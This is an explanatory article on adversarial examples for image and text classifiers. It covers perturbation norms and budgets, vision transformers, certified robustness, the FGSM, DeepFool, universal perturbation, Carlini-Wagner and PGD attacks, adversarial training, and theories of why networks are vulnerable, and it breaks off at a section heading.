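# Adversarial Examples: Why Transformers and Earlier Deep Networks Are Sensitive to Imperceptible Input Changes

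## Small input changes, and how a transformer processes its input

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most research concerns images, where the change can be too small for a person to see. In an often reprinted example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy raised or lowered the colour values in a photograph of a panda by the same tiny amount. GoogLeNet, a deep network trained to recognise objects, labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon" (labels as given in a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). The amount was 0.007 on the network's numerical scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The researchers decided whether to raise or lower each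 value by using the network's gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error rises as that value changes.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the effect in deep networks the year before, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and coined the term "adversarial examples". Image recognition then relied on convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply small filters across the picture. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, process images differently but also have adversarial examples.

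### Scores, margins and budgets

A classifier takes an input x and returns one number for each class, its score. The class with the highest score is the label. (A function called softmax can turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, but it leaves their order alone.) If k is the correct class and sⱼ(x) the score of class j, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the others:

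m(x) = sₖ(x) − max sⱼ(x), over all j ≠ k

Suppose a network gives a panda photograph a score of 9.0 for "panda", 7.5 for "gibbon" and less for every other class. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, here 1.5. An attack succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero, because another class then has the highest score. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls a network robust at an input if the correct class keeps the highest score, and so a positive margin, at every point within a distance ε of that input.

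The perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original, δ = x′ − x. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so δ is a list of 150,528 numbers. Researchers commonly measure its size with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also count the altered pixels, a measure they write as L₀. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed under the chosen norm.

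How much change a budget allows depends on its norm. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every value in the image to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8 steps has an ℓ2 length of about 12. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 is therefore far smaller, despite the larger number. Changing a single colour value by 36 steps uses all of it, and spreading the change evenly over the whole image allows less than a tenth of a step per value.

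Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack does not. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access and consider this realistic, because an attacker without it can train a substitute model, called a surrogate, attack that, and try the result on the original. A perturbation transfers if it also succeeds on a model other than the one it was made on. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. The difficulty depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one drawn at random. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes a targeted method that raises the score of a chosen wrong class while capping the ℓ∞ norm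 and penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The models it attacks include a vision transformer.

### Where a small norm and the human eye disagree

No formula defines which changes a person can notice, so researchers usually require the change to have a small norm instead. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the ℓ∞ norm by arguing that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than one step in pixel value, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. This argument does not cover a budget of 8/255, or eight steps, which can only be justified by the looser claim that people still see the same object in the altered image.

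There is little evidence that the norms model human vision well. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed a good match with human perception without giving evidence. The study then tested people on small image changes. Based on the results, it cautioned against defining "small" by pixel norms or by the alternatives it tried, which included structural similarity (a standard measure of image quality) and distances inside a deep network.

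The norm of a change can be a poor measure of how much a picture changes to a person. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift is almost invisible to people but large in norm, because nearly every pixel takes on a new value. A perturbation of modest norm can also change what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 19. When they instead added random noise of the same norm to the original, the picture still showed a goldfinch.

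Tramèr and colleagues ran their main experiment on handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. Other researchers had already proved a model robust at this radius by showing that, for 87% of test digits, no change within the budget could alter its answer. Tramèr and colleagues edited digits by hand within that budget, and in 88% of cases human labellers agreed on a different digit from the original. The model agreed with the labellers on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same in a region where the right answer changed. Switching to a better distance measure is not an easy fix, because they also prove that constructing one that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

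The size of the budget determines whether a permitted change can alter what an image shows. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.4 is 102 steps out of 255, enough to draw or erase a pen stroke. With a budget of 8 steps, a photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to people, so a network that labels it "gibbon" has made an error. A failure within a small budget is therefore good evidence of a fault, but success doesn't show that the network can handle rotations, shifts or other changes with a large norm.

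### From pixels to class scores

The transformer was first developed for text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The resulting vision transformer (ViT) matched or beat the best convolutional networks when trained on enough images.

The model first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16, gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. A transformer compares every element of its input with every other, so using single pixels as the elements would take about 2.5 billion comparisons, while using patches takes about 38,000. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies this list of values by a learned matrix to get a vector called the patch's embedding, then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. Each element of a transformer's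 input sequence is called a token. The ViT puts one extra token, the class token, in front of the 196 patches.

The embedding step multiplies each patch by a matrix, which is a linear operation, so the embedding of a changed patch equals the original embedding plus the same matrix applied to the change. This step has no threshold that removes small changes.

The 197 vectors then go through a stack of identical layers, 12 of them in the model called ViT-Base. Each layer has two steps:

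z′ = z + SelfAttention(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + FeedForward(Norm(z′))

Norm is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token's vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. The feed-forward step is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it started from. After the last layer, the model normalises the class token's vector once more and computes the class scores from it.

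Tokens exchange information only in self-attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, gave the formula:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Let Z be the matrix with one row per token. The model multiplies Z by three learned matrices to get Q, K and V, whose rows are the tokens' queries, keys and values. The superscript T marks the transpose, which turns the rows of K into columns, so QKᵀ is a square table. The entry in row i, column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, which is high when the two match well. The letter d is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax takes the exponential of each entry in a row and divides it by the total of the row's exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then replaces each token's vector with an average of all the tokens' values,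 weighted by that token's row.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, as Vaswani and colleagues note, so with d = 64 the scores are typically around 8 in size. The exponential makes the weights very sensitive to this scale. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying those scores by eight gives the first token more than 0.999 of the weight, close to what the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a nearly one-hot regime, in which training gradients scale badly. Each transformer layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. ViT-Base has 12 per layer, each with d = 64.

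A perturbation changes Q, K and V in this formula at once. If it alters a single patch, that patch's key changes in the first layer, and so does every other token's score against it. The weights in a row must add up to 1, so a rise in one lowers the others. A change in one corner of the image can therefore reach all 197 tokens in one layer, whereas a convolutional filter passes it only to neighbouring positions, so it takes several layers to cross the image.

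For text, a program called a tokeniser first cuts the input into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole and rare ones are split into fragments. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. Each token has its own row in a learned table, and that row is its embedding. The later layers work much as they do for images, except that in models that generate text, a mask removes later tokens from each average. The difference between text and images matters for attacks because a colour value can change by just 1/255, while replacing a word switches its embedding to a different row of the table in a single jump.

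### The smallest perturbation that changes the answer

For a given model and input there is a smallest perturbation that makes the label wrong. Call its size ρ(x):

ρ(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that the model mislabels x + δ

If the model already mislabels x, ρ(x) is zero. Otherwise ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest error, so computing it would settle how robust the model is at x. In principle, one could do this by choosing a budget ε and finding the lowest margin anywhere within it. If that margin is positive, ρ(x) is larger than ε, and one tries a larger budget; if not, one tries a smaller one. But the lowest margin is hard to find. Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the closest image with a given wrong label, called the exact computation a hard problem and used an approximation. The problem turned out to be NP-hard even for simple networks, so the running time of every known exact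 method can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

So researchers approach ρ(x) from two sides. A successful attack exhibits a perturbation that works, and the smallest one that works cannot be larger. A proof covers every input up to some distance, the certified radius, and the smallest perturbation must lie beyond it:

certified radius < ρ(x) ≤ size of the perturbation found

A failed attack adds nothing to this inequality, because it may have failed either because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because its search missed one. The same ambiguity affects robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Since the attack can miss adversarial examples, the measured figure is never below the true one and may be far above it. Certified figures can err only by being too low.

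One way to obtain a certified radius uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Formally it is the smallest L for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If the margin, taken as a function of the image, has Lipschitz constant L, then a perturbation of size ε can lower it by at most Lε, and the label is safe while ε is below m(x)/L. The panda with a margin of 1.5 and an L of 10 has a certified radius of 0.15, just above 36/255. That is the ℓ2 radius at which *LipShiFT* (2025) reports guarantees for a transformer-based image model designed to have tight Lipschitz bounds. In practice one rarely knows L and works with an upper estimate. A loose estimate still gives a valid proof, but the radius shrinks in proportion.

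The certified radius and the upper bound can be far apart. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, measured both on small transformers that classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, changing one word's embedding at a time in ten test sentences. To find the upper bound, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and took the distance to the nearest one that flipped the label. The average certified radius in ℓ2 distance was 0.483 with one layer, 0.149 with two and 0.072 with three, while the average upper bound was 1.005, 1.103 and 1.090. The three models were about equally accurate and the upper bound changed little, so most of the widening probably comes from the proof method losing precision with each layer. Some of the gap may also come from the upper bound, because the search tried only words, while the proof covers every point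 around the original embedding, including points that correspond to no word.

The gap between the certified radius and the upper bound is the range of sizes for which we don't know whether an adversarial perturbation exists. In the one-layer model, the proof shows that a change of size 0.3 to one word can't flip the label of a typical sentence. The three-layer model classifies reviews just as well, but 0.3 is four times its average certified radius and less than a third of its average upper bound, so an adversarial perturbation of that size may or may not exist.

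## Early attack experiments on deep networks

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. From 2004 on, researchers studied how spammers could get a message past a filter by changing some of its words. Early evasion work covered only linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and others with similarly simple decision regions, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack more flexible classifiers, including neural networks. They tested the attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add content to a file but not remove any. Adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to get past a linear detector, and the non-linear ones failed too, as *Towards Adversarial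 Malware Detection* (2018) recounts.

These changes could be visible, as when a spam message contained extra words. In image recognition, Szegedy and colleagues found that a tiny change could cause a misclassification in every network they studied and for every image they tried. Researchers had assumed that a network that classifies a picture correctly would also classify nearly identical pictures correctly, since a tiny change doesn't alter what the picture shows. Over the next four years, Szegedy's group and others developed a series of attacks, all first tried on convolutional or simpler fully connected networks because the vision transformer did not appear until 2020.

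### Searching for the nearest image with a wrong label

Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to solve this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that the network labels x + δ as l, and every value in x + δ lies between 0 and 1

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. The first is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one class to another and gives no sign of getting closer. They replaced it with the network's loss, a smooth quantity that falls as the network gives l more probability:

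minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), with every value in x + δ between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how heavily large perturbations are penalized. If c is too high, the solution leaves the label unchanged, and if it is too low, the perturbation is larger than it needs to be. The researchers therefore solved the problem for a range of values of c, looking for the closest image that the network labelled l. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimization method that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. This procedure would give the exact answer for a convex loss, where any local minimum is also a global one. A deep network's loss has many local minima and the solver can stop at one that isn't global, so the perturbations it finds may be larger than the smallest possible.

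One target was AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. With "ostrich" as the chosen label, the search altered pictures of other things so that the network labelled them ostriches. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as √(Σδᵢ²/n), the root-mean-square change per pixel value. It averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, over 64 randomly chosen examples.

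MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels, allowed more systematic tests. Adversarial perturbations with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, about 15 steps out of 255, made two small networks with two hidden layers each misclassify every training image. Random noise did far less damage, so the direction of a perturbation evidently matters much more than its size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either perturbation, caused no errors in the two networks on the same images. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

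The researchers then fed each network the images they had made for the others. The results were uneven, though people often cite this experiment as proof that adversarial examples transfer. Images made for the larger of the two networks fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while images made for the smaller one fooled the larger 6.6% of the time. A third network, built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input), erred on less than 3% of the images made for either. Perturbations made for the smaller network gave a 21.1% error rate in a linear classifier kept deliberately crude by a heavy penalty on large weights, but this is little evidence of transfer because the classifier already misread 21% of the same images without any perturbation. Perturbations made for the crude classifier did transfer well, with error rates of 47% and 48% in the two networks, but at 0.14 they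 were more than twice as large as those made for the two networks.

A second experiment tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half and network C on the second. They computed perturbations of the test digits for each network, then scaled the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1 and tested them again. Each cell gives the error rate at the original distortion, about 0.06, followed by the rate at 0.1.

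| Perturbation made for | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | 100%, 100% | 26.2%, 98% | 5.9%, 43% |
| B (first half) | 6.25%, 96% | 100%, 100% | 5.1%, 22% |
| C (second half) | 8.2%, 27% | 8.2%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Random noise | 2.2%, 2.6% | 2.6%, 2.8% | 2.4%, 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations fooled a network trained on other data only 5% to 8% of the time. That is above the roughly 2% that noise produces, but too low for a good black-box attack. Enlarging them to 0.1 raised the rate to between 22% and 50%, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. Size probably matters because the search stops as soon as the first network's label changes. The perturbation then barely crosses that network's decision boundary and doesn't reach the other network's, which lies in much the same direction but slightly further away.

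### One step along the gradient

An attack that solves a series of optimisation problems for every image is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss of a network with weights θ on image x with correct label y, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient, which has one number gᵢ for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. A small perturbation that changes each pixel value by δᵢ changes the loss by about Σgᵢδᵢ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, giving a total of ε·Σ|gᵢ|. A pixel with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as one with a large gradient. Computing the perturbation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

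The formula gives the worst possible perturbation if the network's response is linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work on deep networks because they considered these close to linear over short distances. The formula was exact for logistic regression, a linear model that they trained to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of MNIST test digits and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is 64 steps out of 255 and plainly visible. The researchers defended it by arguing that each pixel in these images essentially records ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

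The method is faster but less precise because it only tests whether one particular step of size ε succeeds, rather than searching for the smallest perturbation that would.

### DeepFool's shorter perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, went back to looking for the smallest perturbation but kept the idea of treating the network as linear. For a linear classifier with two classes, the label depends on the sign of f(x) = wᵀx + b, and the boundary is the flat surface where f is zero. The shortest way there is straight across:

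δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

A deep network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces w by the gradient of f at the current image, takes the step, recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats until the label changes. With many classes, it first estimates how far away each wrong class k is. If y is the current label, the estimate is

|sₖ(x) − s_y(x)| / ‖∇sₖ(x) − ∇s_y(x)‖₂

and the step goes towards the nearest. Because the steps tend to end on the boundary itself, the final perturbation is stretched by 2% to reach the other side.

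Like the certified radius, this estimate is a margin divided by a rate of change. But DeepFool uses the rate at a single point, and the rate can be higher or lower further along, so the estimate guarantees nothing until the search finds an image with a different label.

DeepFool usually fooled the network in fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the length of the image, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method at the smallest ε that fooled 90% of images. Part of this gap comes from the choice of norm, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured length in ℓ2 and the fast gradient sign method spreads its change over every pixel. Measured in ℓ∞ on smaller networks, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. DeepFool's main advantage over L-BFGS was speed. On one network for CIFAR-10, a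 collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the two methods found perturbations of almost equal length, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that an imprecise attack can give a misleading measure of robustness. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on images made with the fast gradient sign method, and tracked its robustness using both that method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method, the less precise of the two, showed a larger benefit than DeepFool did. It also failed to show that robustness fell after the first round of extra training.

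### One perturbation for most images

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single perturbation v could change a network's label for most images at once. They looked for a v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε, and the label of x + v differs from the label of x for at least a chosen share of all images

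Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and works through a set of training images, skipping any whose label the current v already changes. For each of the others, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition to v that would change the label, adds it, and shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit. Shrinking v may undo some earlier successes, so the algorithm goes through the set several times until v changes the labels of enough images.

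The researchers computed a single perturbation, v, from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. They limited its ℓ∞ norm to 10, compared with about 250 for a typical image. Across six convolutional networks, v changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the predicted labels, including labels that were already wrong. On one of the networks, CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average image, changed 85% of labels, while random perturbations of the same norm changed 10%. A v computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of new images.

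Such perturbations also worked across architectures. One computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels assigned by each of the other five networks, while one computed on GoogLeNet changed 39% to 46%. These rates are much higher than those Szegedy and colleagues found between MNIST networks, though the experiments differ in nearly every respect, including the relative size of the perturbations.

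To explain why one perturbation could work for so many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many photographs. Each one is perpendicular to the decision boundary near its image, so together they show which way the boundary faces in different places. These directions lay largely within a small number of dimensions. If they had been unrelated, no single perturbation could have done much better than noise. A random perturbation drawn from the 100 most important directions fooled nearly 38% of new images, about four times as many as an ordinary random perturbation of the same length. Extra training on universal perturbations helped little. It cut the fooling rate for one network from 93.7% to 76.2%, and a second round left it at 80.0%.

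### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to Szegedy and colleagues' original problem and looked at the details of how to solve it. They wanted a stronger attack to test a defence called defensive distillation, which their attack then broke. In its ℓ2 form, for a target class t, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max sⱼ(x′) − sₜ(x′), −κ ), with the inner maximum over all j ≠ t

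With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the target's score, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. Setting κ above zero makes the search continue until the target's score exceeds the highest other score by κ. Carlini and Wagner used this to make adversarial examples that transfer to another network, much as Szegedy and colleagues had done by enlarging their perturbations.

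The choice of f matters because, when a network is almost certain of the correct class, the softmax probability of any other class hardly responds to small changes in the image. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of the usual loss was around 2⁻²⁰ near the original image but 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the search changes the label without keeping δ small. Differences between scores avoid this problem because they change almost linearly as the image moves from the original to the adversarial version. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the worst produced perturbations about three times as large as those from the best.

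To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they wrote the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w, which can take any value. They also rounded the result to whole steps out of 255 and repaired any damage this did to the attack. Most earlier work had ignored rounding, even though saving an image erases any perturbation that exists only between two steps.

The new attack needed much smaller changes than DeepFool to move an image into the easiest wrong class. On CIFAR-10, its changes had an average ℓ2 length of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the averages were 0.32 and 0.91. The new attack also succeeded on every image for every kind of target, while the fast gradient sign method succeeded 2% of the time when aimed at a random class on Inception v3.

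Carlini and Wagner wrote that the ℓ∞ version of their attack could give an ImageNet picture any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their average changes were about one step out of 255 for the easiest class, one and a half for a random class and two and a half for the hardest. The last two are larger than a lowest-bit change, but still too small to see.

### Projected gradient descent

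The Carlini-Wagner attack was often ten to a hundred times slower than its predecessors, and in the ℓ∞ norm it had a serious rival that was much simpler. Kurakin and colleagues had broken the fast gradient sign method into many small steps. For the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, this iterated version did slightly better than Carlini and Wagner's own attack, with an average ℓ∞ size of about 0.008 against 0.009. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took up the iterated attack under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

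xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The search starts at a random point within the budget around the original image. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss L at the current image and moves every pixel value up or down by α, according to the gradient's sign. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its limit. With a budget of 8 levels out of 255 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at its original value and always moves upwards reaches its limit after four steps. It stays there unless the sign of its gradient flips. The fast gradient sign method would move the pixel to the limit in one step, using a gradient that may be different at the new image.

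PGD can get stuck on a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not necessarily the highest in the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues examined this by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of ten images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The runs typically ended about as far apart as random points in the region, but for each image the final losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find a much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist where such searches rarely go.

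### Training on adversarial examples

Researchers have tried adversarial training since the first attacks on deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues continually added new adversarial examples to the training data of a small MNIST network, mainly to reduce its errors on ordinary digits. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a standard penalty on large weights, but only when they also perturbed the outputs of the inner layers. Generating examples with L-BFGS required a lot of computation. The fast gradient sign method let Goodfellow and colleagues generate new examples at every training step, and they trained on the average of the losses for the original and perturbed images. Their maxout network's error rate on fast gradient sign examples dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more.

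Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of such training as a single formula:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most for fixed weights, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. For each batch of images, training runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst perturbation shows how to lower the worst-case loss. Deep networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily in the experiments.

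When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on examples from the weaker fast gradient sign method learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that method produces, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD). Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even though networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks reached lower losses on the perturbed images.

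The table gives the accuracy of the two main networks after training with PGD. "Transferred" means the researchers computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy of the network.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps from 20 starts (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
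| PGD, transferred | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The MNIST result was a large advance, since the same network with normal training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method alone. The adversarially trained network's resistance was tied to the perturbation size used in training, though, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε exceeded 0.3. CIFAR-10 proved much harder, and the strongest attack caused the network to misclassify more than half of the test images. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.2% for the wider CIFAR-10 network with normal training. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

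### Found and missed adversarial examples

The experiments from 2013 to 2017 showed that networks with excellent test accuracy fail under very small perturbations, but they could not show that a network is free of such failures. On MNIST, after adversarial training, one run of 40 PGD steps left 93.2% of the digits correctly classified. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 20 random starts of 40 steps, and 89.3% with 20 random starts of 100 steps. The network, digits and perturbation budget were the same each time, so the shorter searches had missed errors that the longer ones found. DeepFool's perturbations had similarly looked close to minimal until Carlini and Wagner found some that were a fifth as long on a similar task.

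Mądry and colleagues point out that a low worst-case loss in the min-max formula guarantees that no allowed perturbation fools the network. But PGD finds only the highest loss its search reaches, and the true maximum can be higher. Their evidence that it is rarely much higher comes from running the same kind of search many times, so we can infer little from it about what a different kind of search might find.

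Testing every perturbation is infeasible. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit could only rise or fall by the full budget, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ versions to check, a number with 237 digits. A proof of robustness would avoid this search, but Carlini and Wagner noted that proofs were much harder to carry out in practice than attacks, and that every attempt up to 2016 had relied on approximations.

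## Why small changes can fool any deep network

Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network could classify new photographs so well and still fail on near copies of them. They suggested, as a possible explanation, that the failures lie in small "pockets" of the input space. These would be so improbable that a test set almost never includes an image from one, yet so densely scattered that nearly every test image is close to one. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line although every point has one arbitrarily close by. They wrote that they did not know how often such inputs appear.

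A network's scores change continuously with its input, so if "gibbon" scores higher than "panda" at one point, it also does at every point close enough. Errors therefore fill regions with some volume, and the question is how large these regions are and what shape they have. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 along the direction given by the signs of the gradient and recorded the ten class scores. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes. Universal perturbations are also hard to reconcile with the idea that errors lie in tiny pockets, since a single fixed change would have to land in a separate pocket near most of 50,000 photographs.

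Szegedy and colleagues also calculated a limit on how much a network can magnify a change to its input. This maximum magnification, called the Lipschitz constant, is at most the product of the constants of the network's layers. For the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, they computed upper bounds ranging from 2.75 for the first to 11 for the fifth, which multiply to about 790,000. They stressed that such large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist.

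### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are too close to linear, which is nearly the opposite of the pockets. A linear classifier computes a score wᵀx, and a perturbation δ changes it to

wᵀ(x + δ) = wᵀx + wᵀδ

As in the fast gradient sign method, the worst perturbation for an ℓ∞ budget of ε is δ = ε·sign(w). It shifts the score by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average magnitude of the weights w. For a given m, the shift grows in proportion to n, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

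A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 input values. Suppose all the weights have the same magnitude m, and compare two perturbations that both change every input value by ε. The first increases values with positive weights and decreases those with negative weights, which shifts the score by 150,528εm. The second chooses each sign by a coin toss, so most of its contributions cancel, and the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √150,528 × εm, or about 388εm. The first shift is therefore about 388 times the standard deviation of the second.

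If the panda's margin of 1.5 is a linear function of the image, and an aligned change of one step out of 255 just erases it, then random noise of one step per value would typically move the margin by 0.004. Noise would have to change every value by 388 steps to move the margin by 1.5, which is more than the whole pixel range. Real weights differ in magnitude, which lowers the required change, to about 310 steps if the weights follow a bell curve.

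The calculation explains very well why random noise is harmless, but it is less convincing on why the aligned change is harmful, because a large n does not by itself make it so. Suppose we double the width and height of every picture by copying each pixel into a block of four, and divide each weight by four. The scores stay the same, n becomes four times as large, and m falls to a quarter of its previous value. Since εmn is unchanged, the attack is exactly as strong as before, while random noise has half its previous effect. The attack succeeds when εmn is large compared with the margin. That happens when a classifier relies on many faint cues, and the linear argument does not explain why a classifier would rely on them.

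Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer. They conjectured that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and so share its weak directions. To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier and to an RBF network, whose confidence falls off with distance from stored reference points. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. Some of this agreement probably comes from digits that look alike. In another test, they averaged twelve networks trained from different random starts. Perturbations computed for only one of the twelve still gave the average an error rate of 87.9%, so the weak directions can't be specific to a single training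 run.

Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, consist of many linear pieces joined together. In its strict form, the linear explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the joins along the line between the two images and found many of them, more than in random directions. The paper concluded that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. It does falsify the strict form, but a count of joins does not measure how sharply the slope changes at each one, and a function made of many short pieces can still be nearly linear. PGD is better evidence that the bends matter, because it fools networks trained to withstand a single straight step.

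### Geometry in many dimensions

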